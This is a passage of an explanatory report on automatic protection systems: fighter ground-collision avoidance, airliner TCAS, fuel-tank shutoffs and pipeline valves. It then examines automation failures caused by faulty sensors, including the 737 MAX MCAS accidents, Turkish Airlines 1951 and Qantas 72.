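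A hypothetical fighter diving at 200 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees loses 100 metres of height every second. If rolling upright takes one second and the pull-up uses another 140 metres, the recovery has to begin about 240 metres above the ground, 2.4 seconds before impact. Few pilots would deliberately wait that long, so if an aircraft is still diving at that height, its pilot probably can't pull up or doesn't know they need to.

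This lateness is deliberate. One of the design rules Air Combat Command lists is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots dive at targets and fly low through valleys as part of their job, so a system that pulled up at 500 metres would ruin attacks that were going well and could expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the actual system.

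In its first save, the system recovered an aircraft from a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Another F-16 pilot died in a crash the same month, when the Air Force had just begun fitting the system. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how the system later saved a foreign trainee who had lost consciousness from the forces of a manoeuvre.

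By late 2024, Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* credited the system, which the company makes, with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Before the Air Force installed it, DefenceTalk had reported a forecast that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. Within about ten years, the system had therefore saved more people than forecast.

These figures come from organisations with an interest in the system, but they are better evidence than a railroad's count of interventions, because when a machine acts two seconds before impact, there is little doubt that a crash would otherwise have happened. Acting late makes the benefit easier to count and also reduces spurious actions.

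The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The count of saves is not enough to test this claim, because that would also require knowing how many aircraft with the system hit the ground anyway. Acting late also leaves little room for error. In the example, a delay of half a second uses up 50 metres of height, so the map and the height measurement have to be very accurate.

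In this case the official recommendation came after the system was already in use, the reverse of the usual order. In 2020 a national commission on military aviation safety cited the system's success and called for ground and air collision avoidance to get higher priority, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The commission could point to real rescues, which an investigator recommending a system after a single accident usually can't do. The F-35 fighter received the system in 2019, and the Air Force is working on a version that also prevents collisions between aircraft.

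### Airliners: commands that pilots have to follow

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be closest to each other. Two aircraft 12 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres per second have 30 seconds until they are closest. When the remaining time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, the system issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb" or "descend". The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one directs its crew to climb and the other directs its crew to descend.

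On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying passengers to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels were flying towards each other at the same height near Überlingen. Learmount, writing in FlightGlobal, reconstructs the events from the flight recorders and the control tapes. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began to do so within 7 seconds. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, then issued a command to climb. The crew decided to continue descending, and the controller may have reinforced that decision by repeating his instruction 7 seconds later. They also ignored a second, more urgent command to climb. The 757's crew had immediately obeyed their own TCAS command to descend.

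A protective system can be worse than none if only some people obey it. Without TCAS, the 757 would have stayed level and the Tupolev would probably have passed beneath it. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The danger arose because only one crew obeyed, and the 757's instruction to descend depended on the other crew climbing.

The rules at the time did not settle whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the International Civil Aviation Organization gave the captain full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict, with TCAS as one aid. Most domestic Russian aircraft did not have TCAS, so their pilots were used to following the controller. An investigator could therefore understand why the Tupolev's crew wrongly overrode TCAS.

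FlightGlobal reports that the German investigators, the BFU, described TCAS as a semi-automatic last line of defence whose design allows pilots no response to a command except following it. This is why they proposed making compliance compulsory, one of their 21 recommendations. Others listed by FlightGlobal concerned staffing at the Zurich control centre, backup communications, and equipment that would automatically show controllers the TCAS commands pilots had received. Such equipment would address a problem that compulsory compliance doesn't solve, since a controller who doesn't know about a command may keep contradicting it.

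A letter to FlightGlobal called compulsory obedience to TCAS misguided. Its writer argued that nobody should make a manoeuvre compulsory without knowing that it works, and that TCAS's logic fails in some conflicts between three or more aircraft. He thought the Tupolev's crew had believed they were in such a conflict. He also found it hard to imagine a better occasion for TCAS to reverse its commands, but it didn't, because the situation did not meet the technical conditions.

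These objections are sound, but they don't justify a general permission to disobey. A pilot at night has no good way to recognise the rare conflict that the logic handles badly, and would probably disobey correct commands more often than wrong ones. The better remedy is to fix the logic. European regulators required a later version of the software that improved the reversals. International rules now tell pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if the controller says otherwise.

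Pilots do not always follow the commands as the designers expected. TCAS assumes that a pilot will begin to respond within about 5 seconds and will climb or descend at a certain rate. In radar recordings from the Boston area that MIT Lincoln Laboratory published in 2007, only about one response in eight met this assumption. Most of the other pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in about a quarter of cases the aircraft moved in the opposite direction. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged for themselves, so not all of these cases were dangerous. The recordings are old, but they suggest that a rule alone does not make pilots follow the commands reliably.

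Since 2009, Airbus has also offered an autopilot that flies the commanded manoeuvre itself. For a few seconds the machine senses, analyses, decides and acts, but the pilots can disconnect the autopilot if they disagree. This should remove most slow and weak responses. It also makes a wrong override less likely, because the pilots have to interrupt a manoeuvre in progress, whereas before they only had to fail to start one.

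An unnecessary TCAS command does more harm when the autopilot obeys it immediately. Such commands often occur when an aircraft climbs quickly towards an assigned height 1,000 feet below another aircraft. The crew know they will level off, but TCAS detects that the two aircraft are converging and issues a command. The resulting manoeuvre can throw an unbelted flight attendant off balance and may bring the aircraft closer to a third. Designers have made these commands less frequent, without making TCAS less sensitive, by having the autopilot approach the assigned height more gently.

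### Fuel tanks: the Buncefield explosion

Time pressure played little part in the Buncefield accident. At about 7 p.m. on 10 December 2005, a pipeline began filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, with petrol at 550 cubic metres an hour. The gauge reading stopped changing at about 3 a.m. although petrol kept flowing in, and the tank should have been full by 5:20 a.m., according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). Petrol then overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at about 6 a.m. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) calls it Britain's most expensive industrial disaster, with damage of more than $1.6 billion.

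The staff had more than two hours between the gauge sticking and the tank filling, compared with the train driver's 10 seconds. But the display they would normally have consulted was wrong, and its alarms did not sound because they depended on the same gauge.

The tank also had automatic protection, a separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling. The depot did not know that this protection, like the warning, was not working. Brazier (2011) explains in *Buncefield why did it happen* that the switch was disabled by its test lever, which somebody had left in the wrong position because the people who installed and maintained the switch did not understand how it worked.

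The gauge had stuck repeatedly since it was serviced in August 2005. According to a causes map published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, staff had started using alarm clocks to time the filling. This workaround was sensible and shows that they distrusted the gauge, but it also let the depot keep operating with a known fault. The gauging system could compare the expected movement of a tank's level with the measured one, but according to another Joint Research Centre document, nobody had set up this function correctly for Tank 912 that night.

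That function could have detected the fault without a second sensor in the tank. If the tank is 25 metres across, its surface area is about 490 square metres, and petrol flowing in at 550 cubic metres an hour should raise the level by about 1.1 metres an hour, or nearly 20 centimetres in ten minutes. If the gauge doesn't move for ten minutes, either it is faulty or the petrol is going somewhere else, and operators should know about either problem.

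The official inquiry, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, published *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* in 2007. Nine of its recommendations concern keeping fuel in the tank more reliably. Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes* quotes the central one, that every system must automatically stop the supply to a dangerously full tank by means "fully independent of the tank gauging system". The Board also wanted owners to proof test the whole arrangement, from the level detector to the valve, and to meet the British edition of IEC 61511, the process-safety standard described earlier. It recommended that the receiving depot be able to stop or divert the fuel without relying on somebody at the other end of the pipeline.

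The switch needs to be independent of the gauge because a stuck float would disable both if they shared it. The Board also asked the industry to look for ways to detect a full tank without using parts inside it. At Buncefield, the gauge and the switch were physically separate, but separate wiring could not protect them from the poor supervision of maintenance that affected both.

Like a train's braking curve, the automatic system's limit must leave time to act. If detecting the level and closing the valve take two minutes, another 18 cubic metres of petrol will flow in and raise the level in the example by about 4 centimetres. A switch 4 centimetres below the rim would therefore stop the flow just in time, but a sensible designer would add a generous margin. The calculation is simpler than for a train because the flow rate is steady and the size of the tank doesn't change.

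A needless closure interrupts the delivery, and if the valve shuts quickly, the moving fuel may cause a pressure surge that damages the pipeline. The designer can make the valve close more slowly, but must then set the switch a little lower. These are mainly engineering drawbacks that a company can estimate in advance, so the argument over spurious action is much easier to settle than for TCAS.

The measured benefit is less certain. Disasters like Buncefield are too rare for a few years of data to show a decline, and an automatic shutoff at a high level doesn't prove that the tank would have overflowed, since an operator might still have acted. The case for the Board's recommendation rests mainly on the reliability of the parts and on test results. It also depends on companies keeping the protection in working order, which the depot had failed to do.

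### Pipelines: who should close the valve

At 6:11 p.m. on September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline ruptured under a residential area of San Bruno, California. The gas ignited, eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the federal pipeline regulator, identifies the probable cause as a badly welded pipe section from 1956 and PG&E's failure to find it. The NTSB also found that the lack of automatic or remote-control valves made the consequences of the rupture worse.

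PG&E needed 95 minutes to stop the gas. An operator in its control room later said that he had known within 7 minutes which line had broken. But 44 minutes after the rupture, a colleague and a superintendent at the scene still agreed that the broken pipe was one of the smaller ones that distribute gas to homes. Two mechanics had reported to a company yard on their own initiative 24 minutes after the rupture. They stayed there for another 31 minutes, then drove to the valves and closed the first at 7:30 and the second at 7:46. The control room could have reduced the flow earlier by closing some other nearby valves remotely, but it did not close them until 7:29.

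Most of the gas that escaped passed through valves that were still open. PG&E estimated the total release at 47.6 million cubic feet. The 1.5 miles of pipe between the two valves can have held no more than about 2 million, based on figures for how much gas a pipe holds in the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024), a study that Congress asked for. Even the fastest valve can't stop all of the rest, because a person or a system first has to detect the rupture, but closing the valves after 20 minutes would have kept a large part of it in the pipe.

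PG&E had considered automatic and remote-control valves in 2006 and decided that they would do little for safety. It argued in a memorandum that most damage occurs in the first 30 seconds, before any valve could close. This argument is serious because a valve can't prevent the first burst of flame. The NTSB replied that the heat released is proportional to how long the gas flows, and that the fire had kept firefighters out and destroyed buildings that would have sheltered people in a shorter fire. The medical examiner attributed none of the deaths to the blast. However, that doesn't establish how many people would have survived if the valves had closed sooner, and the NTSB claimed only that the delay increased the damage and the risk.

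An automatic shutoff valve closes when the pressure in the pipe falls too fast. At a station downstream of the San Bruno rupture, the pressure fell from 386 to 200 pounds per square inch in three minutes. The NTSB concluded that this drop would easily have triggered an automatic valve there, and that one upstream would probably have closed too. With a remote-control valve, someone in the control room decides whether to close it. The NTSB asked the regulator to require one type or the other in populated areas and other places where a rupture would do great harm. It had been making similar requests since 1971.

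Operators worry that an automatic valve will close when there is no rupture, because the pressure in a gas pipeline also falls when many customers turn on their heating. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in 2013 that an accidental closure could cut off customers or cause a rupture. EHS Daily Advisor notes that a closure in winter may leave people without heat.

The worry about needless closures is reasonable because ruptures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line has 20 automatic valves and each closes needlessly once in 50 years. The line would then have a needless closure every two and a half years. If it ruptures once in 200 years, that makes 80 needless closures for every rupture. A company can raise the trigger to a pressure drop of, say, 40 pounds per square inch a minute, so that ordinary changes in demand don't set it off. The valve would still close after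 a rupture like San Bruno's but would miss a slower leak.

The NTSB pointed to newer "smart" valves that learn the normal pressure pattern and alert the control room before they close, so that an operator can stop a needless closure. This brings back the risk that an operator will mistakenly stop a necessary one. At San Bruno, the staff disagreed for more than 40 minutes about what had broken, and one of them might well have kept the valve open while trying to find out.

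On July 25, 2010, less than seven weeks before San Bruno, an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. The accident showed that a remote-control valve can work and still not prevent a large spill. The control room received alarms within minutes, but Enbridge took 18 hours to confirm the rupture. It then isolated the broken section at once with its remote-control valves, but about 800,000 gallons of crude oil had already escaped. Enbridge had automated the sensing part of the control loop and made the action easy, but people still had to do the analysis and make the decision, and they misread the alarms.

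PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, responded to both accidents with a rule, *Pipeline Safety* (2022). It requires automatic or remote-control valves, or equivalent technology, on most new and entirely replaced pipelines at least 6 inches across. The operator has to close the valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. That limit doesn't cover the time before identification, so an operator as slow as Enbridge could meet it and still spill oil for 18 hours. To prevent this, the rule defines the signs of a possible rupture and requires written procedures for responding to them, but it sets no equally simple time limit for identifying a rupture.

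The rule doesn't apply to existing pipelines. Safety advocates told the Flathead Beacon that the rule therefore wouldn't have prevented the accidents that led to it. The pipeline at San Bruno, for example, was 54 years old. PHMSA has cited a law that prevents new design and installation standards from applying to existing pipelines, but the NTSB argues that PHMSA already has the authority to require valves on them.

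The National Academies study collected data on how long operators took to close valves after identifying a release. The table leaves out one gas incident in which the two valves were of different types.

| | Manual valves | Remote-control valves | Automatic valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gas** | Average of 4 hours 43 minutes (21 incidents) | 17 and 50 minutes (2 incidents) | No incidents with reported times |
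| **Oil and other hazardous liquids** | Average of 97 minutes (8 incidents) | Average of 30 minutes (15 incidents) | Average of 34 minutes (3 incidents) |

These numbers support replacing manual valves, although two gas incidents is a very small sample. They contain no evidence that automatic valves are faster than remote-control ones, but that comparison leaves out the time before an incident is identified, when automatic valves have their main advantage.

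The amounts released are harder to interpret. For gas, the National Academies found that incidents with manual valves released about 113 times as much as those with remote-control valves, but only four incidents involved remote-control valves. For hazardous liquids, incidents with remote-control valves released 1.5 to 3 times as much as those with manual valves. Companies may have put remote-control valves on the larger pipelines, where any rupture releases more. The faster valves are unlikely to have caused the bigger spills.

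Nine of the study's ten members opposed a general requirement for existing pipelines. Equipping one costs from about $30,000 to more than $1 million per site. The cost is usually near the low end if the company only has to add a remote or automatic mechanism to an existing valve, and can be much higher if it has to install a valve where there is none. At some sites a rupture is so unlikely that the expected benefit is smaller than the cost. The nine preferred to let operators decide case by case, with clearer criteria and stricter inspection. The tenth member doubted that operators would decide in the public interest. PG&E's memorandum supports his doubt, since it didn't directly discuss any of the factors that the regulations required the company to consider. The other nine accepted that stricter rules might become necessary if their approach failed.

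In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the rule for gathering lines, which collect oil and gas from wells, according to PHMSA. In April 2026 the agency proposed giving operators 90 days, up from 14, to make the valves on a new pipeline operational, as PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Valves Get Extra Breather Time* (2026) reports.

### How the five tasks compare

The five systems protect against quite different dangers, but a designer has to answer the same questions about each.

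| | How measurable the limit is | Safe state | Time for a person to act | Cost of a spurious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Train at a red signal** | Well, except for the braking rate | Stopped train | About 10 seconds in the earlier example | Delay |
| **Fighter near the ground** | Well, if the terrain map is accurate | None, but climbing buys time | About 2 seconds in the example above | A spoiled attack |
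| **Airliners on a collision course** | By a prediction that ignores the crews' intentions | None, but moving apart buys time | 15 to 35 seconds | Possible injuries or a new conflict |
| **Filling a fuel tank** | Very well | Closed valve | More than two hours at Buncefield | An interrupted delivery and perhaps a pressure surge |
| **Ruptured gas pipeline** | Poorly for small leaks, well for large ruptures | Closed valves, except for customers who need the gas | Minutes, to limit the fire | Homes without heat, or possibly a new rupture |

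A shortage of time is the most obvious reason for automatic action, and it applies to the fighter and the airliners. At the tank, anyone with a working gauge had plenty of time to stop the flow. The reason for automatic action there is that a person who has to be right every night for thirty years will occasionally be distracted or misinformed, while the limit is easy to measure and stopping the flow does little harm. San Bruno lies somewhere in between. The control room had enough time to act but spent it finding out what had happened, so better pressure sensors, which the NTSB also recommended, might have achieved much of what an automatic valve would have.

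Automatic protection can act early if there is a safe state to move to. A railway can stop a train 200 metres too soon and lose a few minutes. The Air Force can't stop a fighter in mid-air, and pulling up too soon interferes with the mission, so automatic protection has to wait until the last moment and accept a smaller margin. A pipeline company can shut off the gas, but whether that is safe depends on whose safety the designer considers. Closing a valve protects the street above a rupture and may endanger people ten miles away who lose their heating.

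The harm from spurious action also determines how much people disagree about automatic protection. Few object in principle to an independent switch on a fuel tank. The dispute over pipeline valves has lasted more than fifty years because needless closures could be frequent and would harm people who don't benefit from the valve on an ordinary day. Engineers can reduce this harm by improving the sensors, choosing a later limit, or sometimes changing what happens before the limit, as with the autopilot that levels off more gently.

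All five systems still need people. The train driver restarts after an automatic stop and controls the train alone at restricted speed. The fighter pilot has to regain control after the pull-up, and the unconscious trainee would not have survived long if he hadn't woken up. After a pipeline valve closes, somebody has to find the break and restore the supply.

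## Automation that acts wrongly on bad data or in unforeseen conditions

Automatic protection works well when its sensors are right and its designers anticipated the situation. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with a strong tailwind. Its computers blocked reverse thrust and the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft stop, until both main landing gear legs carried enough weight. The spoilers could also deploy once the wheels were turning fast enough. But the aircraft touched down on one leg first and its wheels slid over the water, so the spoilers and reversers stayed blocked for about nine seconds as it rolled along the runway. It ran off the end, and two people died. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists the accident as one of 26 events.

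Nothing had broken, and the rule was sensible, because reverse thrust in mid-air can cause a crash. The accident shows brittleness, which means that a system works well in the conditions it was designed for but fails abruptly outside them. Usually, a sensor gives a wrong value or a design assumption doesn't hold, and the logic runs as designed but produces a dangerous result in the real situation. An engineer who tests the computer afterwards may find no fault.

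The failure can be abrupt because automation sometimes masks a growing problem. In 1994, ice built up on the wings of an ATR-72 airliner as it circled near Chicago in freezing droplets much larger than those its certification covered. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes how the autopilot kept countering a tendency to turn right without the crew's knowledge. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disconnected as designed. The aircraft rolled sharply, and the crew could not recover.

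### Why the Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic nose-down function

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. In response, Boeing made some changes to the aircraft's shape and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface of the tail.

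Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. After the 737 MAX accidents, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, made up of its own staff and specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the certification of the aircraft's flight control system. In a letter introducing the group's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the chair wrote that MCAS had evolved from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. He asked whether poor communication had kept people from considering the consequences.

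MCAS was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor's reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second for up to about 10 seconds, a total of roughly 2.5 degrees. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

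This logic makes sense if the angle really is too high, because the angle falls once the nose comes down. But a faulty sensor can keep showing a high angle whatever the aircraft does, so the cycle does not end on its own. If the pilots undo 95 percent of each movement, they leave only 0.125 degrees uncorrected each time, but after 20 activations the total is 2.5 degrees, the same as one full activation left uncorrected.

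### Three flights with a faulty reading

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia had a repaired left angle-of-attack sensor that was miscalibrated by 21 degrees, and nobody had detected the error, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. On the flight before the accident, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after take-off. The captain noticed the movement and disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

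After landing, the captain told an engineer about a warning light and speed and altitude readings that disagreed. But the maintenance log left out the continuous stall warning and the procedure the crew had used to stop the stabilizer. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the official report, which lists this omission as a contributing factor.

A different crew took off in the same aircraft from Jakarta on 29 October. The captain's control column began to vibrate, which warns of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on his side disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. They corrected it, and 5 seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The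 crew countered each activation until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling 737 MAX pilots to use the cutout switches in such a case and leave them off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, about 59 degrees more than the right one. MCAS activated twice, and the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still set too far nose-down, and the switches had disconnected the electric motor the pilots needed to correct it. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer tried to move the stabilizer by hand and said it wasn't working.

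The crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight recorder captured two brief electric corrections about half a minute before the crash, so somebody had probably switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

### How the safety assessment relied on pilots

To certify the aircraft, Boeing had to classify how serious an unwanted MCAS activation would be. The classes are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and the more serious the class, the rarer the failure must be. Boeing chose "major" for normal flight because it assumed that pilots would readily notice the stabilizer moving, could hold the nose up with the column or correct the stabilizer, and would use the cutout switches if the movement continued. The NTSB notes that Boeing based these assumptions on FAA guidance and used them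 for all its models.

By the usual standards for airliners, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. If unwanted activations happen as often as the first limit allows, and each one destroys the aircraft unless the pilots deal with it, then meeting the second limit requires pilots to fail at most once in 10,000 activations. A process plant can normally claim only that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly here and did not claim a specific failure rate for them. That assumption made the failure seem less serious and allowed a less reliable design.

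Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots got neither a stall warning nor conflicting speed and altitude readings. It also never simulated repeated activations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The real crews had to identify one problem amid several alarms. The most insistent was the stall warning, which normally means that the nose is too high, but the danger was that MCAS was pushing it down.

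The time Boeing allowed for pilots to respond was equally doubtful. FAA guidance tells test pilots to assume 1 second to recognise a malfunction and 3 more to react. Manufacturers seem to have adopted this as a prediction of what airline pilots will do. If pilots respond within those four seconds, MCAS moves the stabilizer only 1.08 degrees, which they can easily handle. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these times. It cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, but people watch automation less closely when it is reliable.

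The pilots also had to respond to a system they did not know existed, because the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual during certification. As a result, the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements did not fully know about the system either.

The review also questioned the calculation for a less common part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can fly). An MCAS failure there counted as "hazardous" and could have a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. The assessment assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope and multiplied this by the probability of the failure, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 was enough to meet the limit. The review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. The multiplication is also valid only if the two events are independent,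 but a system that pushes the nose down by mistake may itself take the aircraft out of normal flight.

Of the three crews with the faulty reading, one landed safely, but none responded as Boeing had assumed. This shows that Boeing couldn't rely on pilots to respond correctly and immediately. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, and investigators studied the successful flight only because the same aircraft crashed the next day.

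### The recommendations and the redesign

The NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, before either final accident report was published. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure whenever they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. Where pilots might respond differently, the manufacturer should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB also asked the FAA to warn foreign regulators, develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations concern diagnostic systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

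These recommendations keep the pilot as a backup and try to make the pilot more reliable in that role. A diagnostic system would have helped the MAX crews if it had identified the bad sensor. But such a system also depends on sensors, and the life-support experiment showed that a confident wrong diagnosis can be worse than no diagnosis.

The joint review put more emphasis on the aircraft itself. Its chair wrote that certification should favour designs that remove or reduce a hazard, "minimizing reliance on pilot action". The reviewers found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Information about it was scattered across many documents and went to separate groups, so few people could see what the whole system might do. The reviewers believed that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, the specialists would probably have asked for more analysis and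 discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The differences on the accident flights were about 20 and 59 degrees. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. Pilots have to train for these failures in a simulator.

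The first two changes need no response from the pilots and would have prevented both accident sequences from developing as they did. The third still relies on pilots, but it gives them more time and requires less of them.

### A wrong height and a badly timed spike

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800, Flight 1951, was approaching Amsterdam at about 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet. The autothrottle, which used that altimeter, switched to the mode for the last moments before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and raised the nose to stay on the approach path as the aircraft slowed.

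The crew had joined the approach path from above, so they expected low power for a while and did not notice that it stayed low. At about 460 feet, the stall warning began. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still connected and moved them back. By the time the captain applied full power, the aircraft was too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

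This is the 2009 accident in Strauch's list of crews who did not notice that an autothrottle had stopped holding their speed. The Dutch Safety Board also found that the same fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's previous eight landings. Both times, the crew disconnected the autothrottle and added power. The board wanted Boeing to make the altimeter more reliable and regulators to ensure that the autothrottle responded better to wrong readings.

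Comparing the two altimeters would have revealed the problem at Amsterdam. The Airbus A330 on Qantas Flight 72 already compared three angle-of-attack readings, and its automatic flight protection still acted on a false one. On 7 October 2008, the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began to send short bursts of wrong data. The flight computers were designed to filter these out by ignoring any reading that jumped too far from the others and using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

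A single spike was therefore harmless, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the computers could accept a second spike as real if it was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. This happened twice on Flight 72. The aircraft's protection against stalling pushed the nose down so sharply that it threw people and objects against the ceiling, injuring 119 of the 315 people on board. The autopilot was already off, but the protection was part of the flight controls and stayed active. The crew regained control and landed at a nearby airfield.

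The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had affected the flight path of an A330 or the related A340. No realistic amount of test flying would have found it. An engineer could have found it by simulating two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, but would have needed a reason to try that interval. Airbus has since changed the filter.

### What lists of accidents can show

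A few cases can't show how common such failures are, so researchers have compiled lists of cases. In 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The crew had pushed the nose down while the autopilot, in a mode for climbing away, adjusted the stabilizer to raise it. The accident led to the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), which examined accidents, incidents, pilots' reports and research on many types of airliner.

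The team often heard that automation had surprised pilots, who asked questions like "Why did it do that?" The team blamed designers, training and regulators as well as crews. It recommended, among other things, checking every airliner's autopilot for behaviour that could lead to dangerous speeds, angles or manoeuvres. Learmount reported the team's warning that the weaknesses it had found could cause more accidents if nobody acted soon. The team also found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation.

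Sheridan and Nadler collected 38 events for the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center (their abstract counts 37). They concluded that most came from fairly simple oversights in equipment, software, procedures or training, and that almost none were random machine failures. But they chose the events to illustrate lessons, and Sheridan judged the causes himself. The list includes a confusing ballot paper, video recorder remote controls and some accidents that did not involve automation.

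Of the 26 events in Gawron's list, 20 date from 1988 to 1996 and only two are later. Most of the list comes from the FAA team, which reported in 1996, so the small number of later events isn't evidence that automation accidents became rare. The list omits Turkish Airlines 1951 and Qantas 72, although its latest event is from 2013. Seven of the events involve the Airbus A320, but the list doesn't include the number of flights made by the A320 or any other type.

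These lists don't include counts of flights, so they can't be used to calculate accident rates. Like other accident records, they also mostly leave out events in which somebody disconnected the automation and no accident followed. Pilots' reports help, but they are voluntary. Gawron cites a finding that not knowing which mode the automation was in was a factor in only 6 percent of reports. The explanation offered is that people can't easily report something they weren't aware of.

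The lists are better at showing which mechanisms recur. Gawron reproduces researcher Charles Billings's analysis of 15 mishaps, in which poor feedback, complexity and closely connected systems come up repeatedly. She also describes a survey in which 47 experts strongly agreed on six statements. One was that automation may do what its designers intended and still be unsafe because the specification left out unlikely but possible conditions.

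A list can also show that there was a warning early enough to act on. In 1991, the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 at Moscow pushed the nose down while the autopilot was raising it. The aircraft pitched wildly up and down before the crew recovered. Three years later, the same kind of conflict between crew and autopilot led to a crash at Nagoya that killed 264 people.

### Comparing sensors, limiting authority and disconnecting

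Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. This is enough if the automation can safely switch off. Boeing had classified the loss of MCAS as a minor failure, so switching it off when the sensors disagree carries little risk, much less than acting on a wrong reading.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor reads falsely high once in 100,000 flight hours. A function that relies on one sensor will activate wrongly at the same rate. A function that needs two sensors to agree will switch itself off needlessly about twice in 100,000 hours, but it will activate wrongly only when both read high together. If their faults were independent, this would happen about once in 10 billion hours. If one fault in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or the same repair mistake, it would happen about once in 10 million hours. That is still a hundred times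 rarer than with one sensor, but common causes account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

A function that has to keep working needs at least three sensors so that two can outvote a faulty one, but the majority can still be wrong. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at the same angle as it climbed after leaving Bilbao, and the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. A designer can reduce this risk by comparing the readings with a different kind of measurement. At Amsterdam, the ordinary altimeters, which work by air pressure, showed that the aircraft was well above the ground.

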